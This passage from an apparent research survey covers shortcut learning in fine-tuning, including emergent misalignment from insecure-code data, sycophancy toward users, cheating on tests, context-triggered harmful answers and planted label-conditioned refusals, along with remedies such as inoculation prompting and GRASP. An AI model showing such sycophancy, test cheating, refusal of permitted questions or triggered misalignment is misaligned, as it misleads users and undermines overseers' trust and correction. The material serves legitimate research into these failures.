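The linear classifier from the four-point example helps to explain why the number of counterexamples needed varies so much. With a share λ of counterexamples, the spurious feature's contribution to the score levels off at ½ × ln((1 − λ)/λ) and never exceeds it. The classifier gets the counterexamples right if the core feature contributes more than that. If the core feature contributes c by the end of training, a sufficient share of counterexamples is

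λ = 1 / (1 + e^(2c))

Suppose a developer has 2,000 examples. An easy core feature that contributes 2.5 by the end of training needs only 0.7% of them, or 14, to be counterexamples. A hard core feature that contributes only 1 in the same time needs 11.9%, or 239. Its contribution is 2.5 times smaller, but it needs 17 times as many counterexamples.

Only the share of counterexamples matters in this calculation, but in the feature-strength experiments the result depended on their number, not their share. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. For example, 0.1% is 200 examples in the experiment with number sequences but only 2 in the one with sentences.

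Adding more counterexamples of one kind may not be enough either. In another of the feature-strength experiments, the researchers trained the model on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth. With code and language, for example, they could add English code labelled X, making code the intended feature, and test on Spanish prose. Across all pairs, the added combination moved nearly every model towards the intended feature, usually by 10 to 20 in log-odds, but the model classified the fourth combination correctly in only 69% of cases. It generally failed when the gap in strength was above about 12.7, and most of the failures involved features such as lying. When the competing feature was leetspeak, the added examples had hardly any effect.

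The three combinations are still ambiguous, because the rule "X if the passage contains code or is in Spanish" fits them as well as "X if it contains code" does. Lovering and colleagues' training data are ambiguous too. No example has the core feature without the spurious one, so the data also fit the rule that a sentence is positive only if it has both. To rule out such combined rules, a developer needs examples of each feature without the other.

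### How pretraining changes the number needed

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining as well as the number of counterexamples. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

Each of the 20 fine-tuning tasks paired a grammatical feature, which was the core feature, with a superficial one. In one task, every positive sentence contained "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing", while negative sentences had neither property. Counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data. The test sentences all broke the correlation and came from new templates, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising the template. A model scored +1 if it always followed the grammatical feature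 and −1 if it always followed the superficial one.

| Words of pretraining | Where the models switched to the grammatical feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never completely, even with 100 counterexamples in 10,000 |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion | partly switched without any |

Individual tasks varied from these overall patterns. When the spurious feature was sentence length, most models followed the grammar without any counterexamples. Title case was much harder to overcome. When it was paired with an irregular past-tense verb as the core feature, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 examples, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

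The models with little pretraining could recognise most of the grammatical features. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on unambiguous data with only one feature to learn, nearly all of them succeeded. Models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two features, and the researchers left failed combinations out of the overall results. So a model can learn to represent grammar with little pretraining, but it needs much more before it tends to use grammar when something simpler also works. This could help explain why RoBERTa did better than BERT on the HANS sentences, where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

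The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words may not be entirely due to the number of words, because RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on other kinds of text, such as news, and had the largest network size the researchers considered.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated Lovering and colleagues' design with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the core feature was present and in a negative tone if it was absent. A separate model scored the tone and supplied the reward. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The core feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature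 was the word "review" before the rating.

When the core feature was relatively easy to extract, models trained without counterexamples earned more reward on prompts that separated the features. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples before the model earned a high reward on new counterexamples.

The 50% figure is doubtful, though. The right response to every counterexample in this design is a negative continuation, so a model that always writes negatively gets them all right. In the hardest task, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when there were many counterexamples. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negatively regardless of the prompt, which would mean it never adopted the core feature.

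Prompts with the core feature alone never occurred in training. More counterexamples improved the reward on these prompts in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks. This is consistent with some models having learned to write positively only when both features were present.

### Supervised and preference tuning

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested tasks closer to the ordinary use of language models. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce good answers, while DPO and KTO also use rejected answers and teach the model to favour the good ones. A spurious pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one task, correct answers to questions about a document always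 contained a date and rejected ones never did.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected:

| Task and spurious pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, correct answers contain a certain word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic, all answers between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
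| Document questions, correct answers contain a certain word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Document questions, correct answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Document questions, answer always late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Document questions, preferred response is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Writing with a tiny vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

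(On two further writing tasks, accuracy was too close to zero in most cases to compare.)

More contamination lowered accuracy sharply in only a few cases, and accuracy even improved with supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic. The type of pattern seems to explain much of this. A model can put "the" or a date into every answer and still be correct, so its accuracy may not change even if it has fully adopted the pattern, but a model that learns to reply "no answer" can't answer correctly. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure reliance on the pattern here, and counting how often the models produced the irrelevant word would have been more informative.

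Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in arithmetic and that supervised fine-tuning is stronger on document questions. But those differences were already present at 10% contamination, and the study had no condition with clean data. Supervised fine-tuning also made three passes through the data instead of one, at a learning rate four to seven times as high. It probably changed the models more, which could explain why their performance rose and fell by larger amounts. In the feature-strength experiments, models adopted the same feature under supervised fine-tuning and DPO whenever one feature was clearly stronger.

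### SpuriVerse: many spurious correlations at once

The experiments so far dealt with one spurious feature at a time. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, asked whether fine-tuning a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) on many spurious correlations helps it resist others it hasn't seen.

The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. For example, a photograph might show someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, which leads the model to answer that it is raining. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.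 This left 124 correlations, each with one original photograph and ten generated images that contain the misleading feature.

Fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on the original photographs, where guessing would give 41%, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The researchers used GPT-4o's errors to select the photographs, so we can learn little from its own score of 15%. The other models' low scores are better evidence that different models share these correlations. Adding a warning about spurious features to the prompt raised accuracy on the photographs to between 42% and 52% for the three models tested.

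For fine-tuning, the researchers split the data by type of correlation, so every correlation in the test was new to the model. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-11B and then Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Fine-tuning data | New misleading photographs | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% / 35% | 73% / 81% |
| Ordinary questions | 49% / 34% | 71% / 80% |
| Original misleading photographs | 59% / 46% | 66% / 81% |
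| Generated misleading images | 80% / 78% | 57% / 67% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71% / 65% | 65% / 74% |

Yang and colleagues also raised the share of misleading cases in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps. As the share rose, both models did better on new misleading images and worse on ordinary questions.

They suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that the drop in performance on ordinary questions shows how much models normally depend on shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the most conspicuous feature suggests the wrong answer in every misleading image. This rule would help on new misleading images and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. It would rely on a new spurious correlation created by the fine-tuning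 data. Mixing in ordinary questions makes the rule less useful, and it did recover part of the lost performance. Testing the models on versions of the generated images without the misleading feature could help separate the two explanations, since a model that understands the scene should do well with or without that feature.

### Diversity of the training examples

The variety of the examples can matter even when none of them contradicts the spurious feature. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to continue short patterns of arbitrary tokens. If the tokens were English words, the right continuation of "cup tree tree, lamp fish" would be "fish", because the second word repeats. For "cup tree cup, lamp fish", it would be "lamp".

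In the most biased version, half of the tokens appeared only in the first role (like "cup" and "lamp") and half only in the second. A network could then memorise each token's role and use the third token to tell which pattern applied, without comparing it with the first two. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two halves, which should make a network that has memorised roles choose the wrong pattern but should not affect one that compares tokens.

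All the networks did almost perfectly on new examples with the familiar roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on fully biased data failed the reversed test, while those trained on unbiased data generalised well. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed the reversed test at every level of bias, including 100%. The fully biased data still fit both rules, but the rules were no longer equally easy to learn. A network can quickly memorise the roles of 100 tokens when each appears about 200,000 times in training. With 10,000 tokens and the same number of examples, it has a hundred times as many roles to memorise and sees each token only about 2,000 times, while the rule for comparing tokens stays the same.

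Training on more kinds of pattern had a similar effect on the networks' internal workings. The researchers replaced a network's internal representation of one pattern with that of the other and counted how often its answer changed to match. With 100 tokens and no bias, the answer changed to match 5% of the time in networks trained on two patterns and 95% of the time in those trained on ten. Much longer training also produced this internal change in networks with small vocabularies.

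These networks were not pretrained, whereas a pretrained language model already has ways of comparing words. The result may still be useful for fine-tuning when a developer can't collect counterexamples, because varying the form of the spurious feature could make it harder to learn than the core feature. This works only for a feature that can vary. If the spurious feature is that the text is in Spanish, for example, using many different Spanish passages doesn't vary it.

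### Why clean fine-tuning data can leave an old correlation in place

A model may also rely on a spurious feature before fine-tuning begins. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a result from Xue and colleagues (2023) to explain why fine-tuning on data without that feature may not remove the reliance. In a linear classifier, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of its feature. If the spurious feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so the weight keeps its pretrained value.

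Suppose a pretrained model gives a weight of 1 to an animal's shape and 2 to the background. A developer fine-tunes it on photographs with the background blanked out, which raises the weight on shape to 1.8. The model now classifies every such photograph correctly, but it still labels a cow on sand as a camel, because the score is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2.

Fine-tuning does correct the model if the backgrounds remain in the photographs but half of them conflict with the animal. Before fine-tuning, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 5% when the background agrees and 73% when it conflicts. With the logistic loss, the conflicting photographs therefore contribute much more to the gradient, and the first step already lowers the weight on the background. The dataset without backgrounds is also free of the spurious correlation, but it has no counterexamples and doesn't correct the model.

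In a deep network, features share many weights, so fine-tuning can change the effect of a feature that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Weight decay would also gradually shrink an unused weight. The linear argument therefore shows only that an inherited correlation can survive fine-tuning on clean data.

Fine-tuning data can also add a second spurious feature to an inherited one. Roh and colleagues give the example of a duck classifier that learned during pretraining to use backgrounds, such as ponds. If most of the ducks in the fine-tuning data are white, the fine-tuned model may rely on both the pond and the colour. In their experiments on recommending films and products, a fine-tuned language model did worse under distribution shift than either the pretrained model or a model trained from scratch on the same task data. Two sets of spurious features could explain this result, although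 the comparison doesn't identify which features were responsible.

LEVI combines the layers of the pretrained model with a small network trained from scratch on the task. Because the small network was not pretrained, the combination should depend less on features that only one of the two has learned. Developers can use LEVI without knowing which correlations the model inherited from pretraining. They would need to know this to add counterexamples, and they often can't access the pretraining data to look for those correlations.

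## Unintended traits that language models pick up from fine-tuning data

In most of the experiments so far, the spurious feature was a property of the input that helped a model choose a label. A language model that writes whole answers can also learn a property of the example answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of these answers word by word, so it trains the model to reproduce any tone or political slant they all share, as well as to do the task. If every example of the task has such a trait, the data don't show whether the developer wants it, or in which situations.

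### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

A language model can also rely on an ordinary spurious feature of the input. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all other reviews scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt included a list of the topics the review mentioned, such as "food" or "ambiance", which made the correlation easier to learn. In the test data the correlation was reversed, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores than those that didn't.

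The model can use the topic list to tell high scores from low ones, but not to find the exact score. It still has to read the review to choose between 3 and 4, but training doesn't penalise it for ruling out the lower scores without reading. Du's network had similarly learned to distinguish between cars and cats, which shared a digit, but not between cars and trucks.

Models fine-tuned on these data were less accurate on the reversed test than models fine-tuned on data without the correlation. The researchers averaged accuracy over at least ten training runs and over the five scores, so that common scores didn't dominate. Adding a sentence to the test prompt saying that any review could have any score, regardless of category, made only a small difference.

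### Inoculation prompting

Wichers and colleagues propose a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt but leaves the training answers unchanged. One of their instructions for the reviews was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The developer leaves this instruction out when using the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the pattern in the scores, training should change the model's behaviour without the instruction less.

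The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, and even the worst did substantially better than a warning at test time. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also worked in a second experiment where food was the spurious topic and the prompts contained no topic lists.

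Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect. Suppose a judge can score how strongly a model shows a trait. Then

change in default behaviour = k × (level in the training answers − level before training with the instruction)

where k is how well the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. For example, let the training answers have a level of 80, the untrained model a default level of 10, and k be 0.8. If an instruction raises the untrained model to 60, training with it raises the default level by 16, to 26. An instruction that already produces a level of 80 leaves the default at 10, and one that produces 90 should push it down to 2.

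The formula predicts that an instruction protects better if it elicits more of the behaviour before training. In the review experiment, the researchers measured elicitation as the untrained model's loss of accuracy when the relation reversed, and its correlation with protection was 0.90. That figure comes from only about nine instructions, including neutral and irrelevant ones, so it may partly reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant instructions. In three other experiments, the correlations were 0.69, 0.57 and 0.57.

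The rule doesn't help in choosing among instructions that the model doesn't follow. None of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2, which has had no training in following instructions, write code that cheats on its tests, yet some of them still protected it well in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that instructions asking for harmful advice often fail to produce it, perhaps because the model refuses before it is fine-tuned. Telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more harmful advice.

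An instruction can also block a trait the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brevity. The model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but hardly any briefer. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt already elicited both traits.

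### Users who were always right

In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues produced sycophancy in Gemma 2B Instruct by training it on 1,000 problems about greatest common divisors. In each, the user proposed a correct solution, and the model's answer praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the steps. These examples fit the rules "confirm the solution if it is correct" and "confirm the solution" equally well. After training, the model often confirmed wrong solutions.

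Inoculation prompting didn't add counterexamples to the second rule, such as examples in which the model corrected a user. Telling the model that the user was right still reduced sycophancy with most wordings, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the problems. The effect depended heavily on the exact wording. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers.

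The developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour before writing any of these instructions. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, at least for toxic replies and code written to cheat on tests.

### Emergent misalignment as shortcut learning

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The models then unexpectedly gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites harmful-answer rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate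 purpose, such as a class on computer security.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that emergent misalignment is shortcut learning. On their account, the way the dataset was made is a common cause of the task (writing insecure code) and a persona (somebody who hides flaws on purpose). Every example contains both, so training strengthens both. They write the model's behaviour as a sum over the personas it could adopt:

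P(answer | prompt) = sum of P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

To illustrate with invented figures, if fine-tuning raises the probability of a malicious persona to 20% for every prompt, and this persona answers harmfully half the time, 10% of the answers to unrelated questions will be harmful. In the educational version, the same code would instead make a teacher persona more likely, and a teacher has no reason to give harmful advice about money.

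To identify the persona without labels, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions about the gradients from the training examples:

1. The persona is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction to produce it, and only the strength of the push varies.
2. The task is complex, so its average gradient is spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes many different kinds of flaw.
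3. The link between task and persona is surprising to the pretrained model, so the push towards the persona is much stronger than the push towards the task.

Under these assumptions, the direction in which fine-tuning changes a weight matrix most is close to the persona's. Let a be the average strength of the persona's push, m the size of the average task gradient, and r the number of directions the task is spread over. Apart from sampling error, the overlap between the two directions is at least

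1 − 2m / (a × √r)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is ten times the size of the task gradient and r is 25, the overlap is at least 0.96. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

### Gradient projection

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, uses this direction to keep the model from learning the persona. It works with LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and learns small corrections to many of the weight matrices.

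1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each correction, find the input direction v and the output direction u that it links most strongly.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the pretrained model. Before each step, subtract from every gradient g its component along this link:

g − (uᵀ g v) × u vᵀ

The second fine-tuning therefore can't strengthen the link much, but it doesn't remove any link that the pretrained model already had. Methods that delete a concept from the model's internal activations would also remove the pretrained model's legitimate uses of that concept.

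The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRASP. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

| Training data | Unwanted trait | Ordinary | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | right-leaning answers on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

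In the first two rows, a high task score means the model still writes insecure code or subtly bad medical advice when the task calls for it. On insecure code, an earlier method that removes labelled concepts from the activations left 0.5% of answers misaligned and had a task score of 84.8%. Projecting gradients away from a direction found with labels also worked after one pass through the data (0.6% misaligned), but the rate rose to 3.3% after two passes.

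The reductions in misalignment involve few answers. Each test had 800, so the fall from 2.7% to 0.5% amounts to fewer than 20 answers.

The financial experiment used real Reddit posts, 2,385 of them right-leaning and 1,022 neutral. Before fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration was 0.336. Fine-tuning shifted that probability by 0.137 without GRASP and by 0.061 with it. The pretrained model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, far above both fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning on these posts made the advice worse. GRASP may have reduced the drift partly by making the model learn less from the posts.

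GRASP needs no labels, but ambiguous data alone still can't determine which traits are unwanted, so GRASP assumes that the surprising part of the data is the unwanted part. If a developer wanted a customer-service model to sound cheerful and collected answers that are all cheerful, GRASP might remove the cheerfulness. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove it.

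### How far the analogy holds

When the correlation in the restaurant reviews is reversed, each review still has a correct label, so we can count the errors of a model that follows the ambiance tag. We can't test emergent misalignment this way, because no label reverses and the question about a quick buck has no single correct answer. The model carries a trait into situations that the training data didn't cover. This resembles shortcut learning in that the data don't separate the task from the trait. The educational version matters because it comes close to providing examples that separate the two.

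Two studies complicate that comparison. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment with ordinary prompts. When they worded the test questions as requests for class materials, like the training prompts, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. An educational prompt should have been safe if the training had only taught the model to act as a teacher.

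Nadaf didn't reproduce the original contrast in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measurement did show a difference in the expected direction. The first training step on insecure code increased the model's preference for misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on educational code did, by about 7% of the effect common to both.

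The third assumption also fits badly with the timing. If the push towards the persona is much stronger than the push towards the task, we would expect the persona to appear first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the persona appears late, when the model has nearly finished learning the task, and that stopping training earlier eliminates it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. Only two of the 12 open models in that study showed the persona consistently. The timing isn't decisive, because a persona could grow from the beginning without affecting many answers until late in training.

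The assumption of a single dominant direction has some support. In the medical and financial experiments, the largest direction accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance in the weight corrections, and was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the second. A style or format shared by all the examples could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the direction is a persona. Better evidence for a persona is that blocking the direction reduced misalignment and mostly preserved performance on the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also extended the theory to personas that need several directions, but each direction has to stand out from the task, and the method depends on choosing the right number to remove.

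The misalignment direction may differ between training datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers reduced misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations. Removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code increased misalignment. Developers therefore can't expect to reuse one direction everywhere. GRASP is less exposed to this problem because it finds a new direction for each dataset.

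Nadaf's results raise a more direct doubt about projecting gradients. Nadaf gave the pretrained Qwen model the same answers after prompts describing the speaker as reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Removing them from the gradients had no effect on misaligned answers (26.6% compared with 26.7%). GRASP projects out different directions, taken from the weight changes of a completed fine-tuning, so both results may be right. Nadaf's results still show that blocking gradients along persona-related directions isn't always enough to prevent misalignment.

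Other explanations don't involve a confounded persona. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution, with lower loss, than giving harmful answers in only one domain. This resembles geometric skew, in which a classifier uses the background because this takes smaller weights. Incidental features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

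### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers often continue training a model on its own answers. In consistency training, they may have the model write several answers to a question and train it on the one it is most confident in, or train it to give the same answer when the question is reworded. This requires no human labels, so nothing in the procedure checks whether the model's consistent answer comes from a learned shortcut.

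In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave each model one of four unwanted behaviours and then applied seven such methods. Two of the behaviours came from the ambiance reviews and from the problems in which users were always right. The table shows how often the behaviour became less common. The last two columns, which also give the average change in percentage points, are for methods that train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it, by matching either its internal activations or its answers.

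| Behaviour | All methods | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with wrong users | 25% of runs | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |
| Relying on ambiance | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Cheating on tests and graders | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |

Consistency training entrenched sycophancy but had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut. Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the behaviour is. Always agreeing with the user is a simple rule that gives similar answers each time, while ways of cheating vary widely between answers.

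As a control, they trained models on a single answer per question, without selection or revision. This hardly changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), whereas having the model revise its answers increased it by 7.8 points. Cheating declined even in the control, so much of that improvement came from training on the model's own answers and didn't require consistency. The increase in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. It averaged 19.8 points in base Llama models but was close to zero in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

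An earlier study found that matching activations or answers reduces sycophancy, but it used ordinary models, whose answers to prompts without a misleading cue were mostly sound. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so even their answers to such prompts often contained the behaviour they were supposed to unlearn.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

A developer whose model has learned to give unsafe medical advice would like to know how often it will also give unsafe advice about home repairs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same trait in others. When the trait's rate in the training domain was plotted against its rate in another domain, on the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy, the points lay close to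 a straight line. The line was roughly the same for different models and training settings, with an R² of at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of domains.

Changing the strength of weight decay or the size of the LoRA corrections altered the slope by at most 0.13. These settings mostly moved a model along the line, so the trait spread less only because the model had learned less of it. A model could become good at the task before it shows much of the trait within the training domain, which could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that stopping early eliminates emergent misalignment with little loss of task performance.

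The choice of layers to train had a larger effect. Training only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84% and the rate for home repairs starts at 16%, the home repair rate rises to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the shallower one. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other domains whichever layers the researchers trained.

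To test the predictions, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the results for the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. For transfer from unsafe advice about extreme sports to medical questions, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer can use such a line for a rough estimate but would still need to test a new model. The method also requires someone to name the trait and choose the other domains in advance.

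### Traits that appear only in some contexts

When harmless examples are mixed into the training data to stop a trait from spreading, the model can learn to show the trait only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, however, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The harmless recipes contradicted the rule "always do harm", but it would have taken harmless fish recipes to contradict the rule "do harm when fish are involved".

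GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt resembled the training data. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. When the model was first trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 harmless conversations reduced the rate with the template to 0.41%, which was still higher than the rate without it.

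Inoculation prompts can act as triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that requested wrong answers. When they repeated this prompt in the test, about 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one in training, even if the wording is different. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a modified form of inoculation prompting. With prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the modified form produced less of it than the ordinary form in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences were within sampling error.

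Training a model on a task in one context can make it worse at the same task in another. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small Gemma model trained on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labeled "Distribution: A" and refused if they were labeled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

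The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were identical. The model could still answer the questions with label B, but it refused to, as Alice does. Alice earned more reward than Bob on the training questions, so training made all of Alice's behaviour more likely, including her refusals on label B, which was absent from the reinforcement learning.

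In a version with six labels, training on any three made the model refuse on the other three. In another, the labels were years, and training on questions from 2025 made the model underperform on those from 2026 and 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these patterns and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select such a pattern if the model already has it, but they don't show how often ordinary training creates one.
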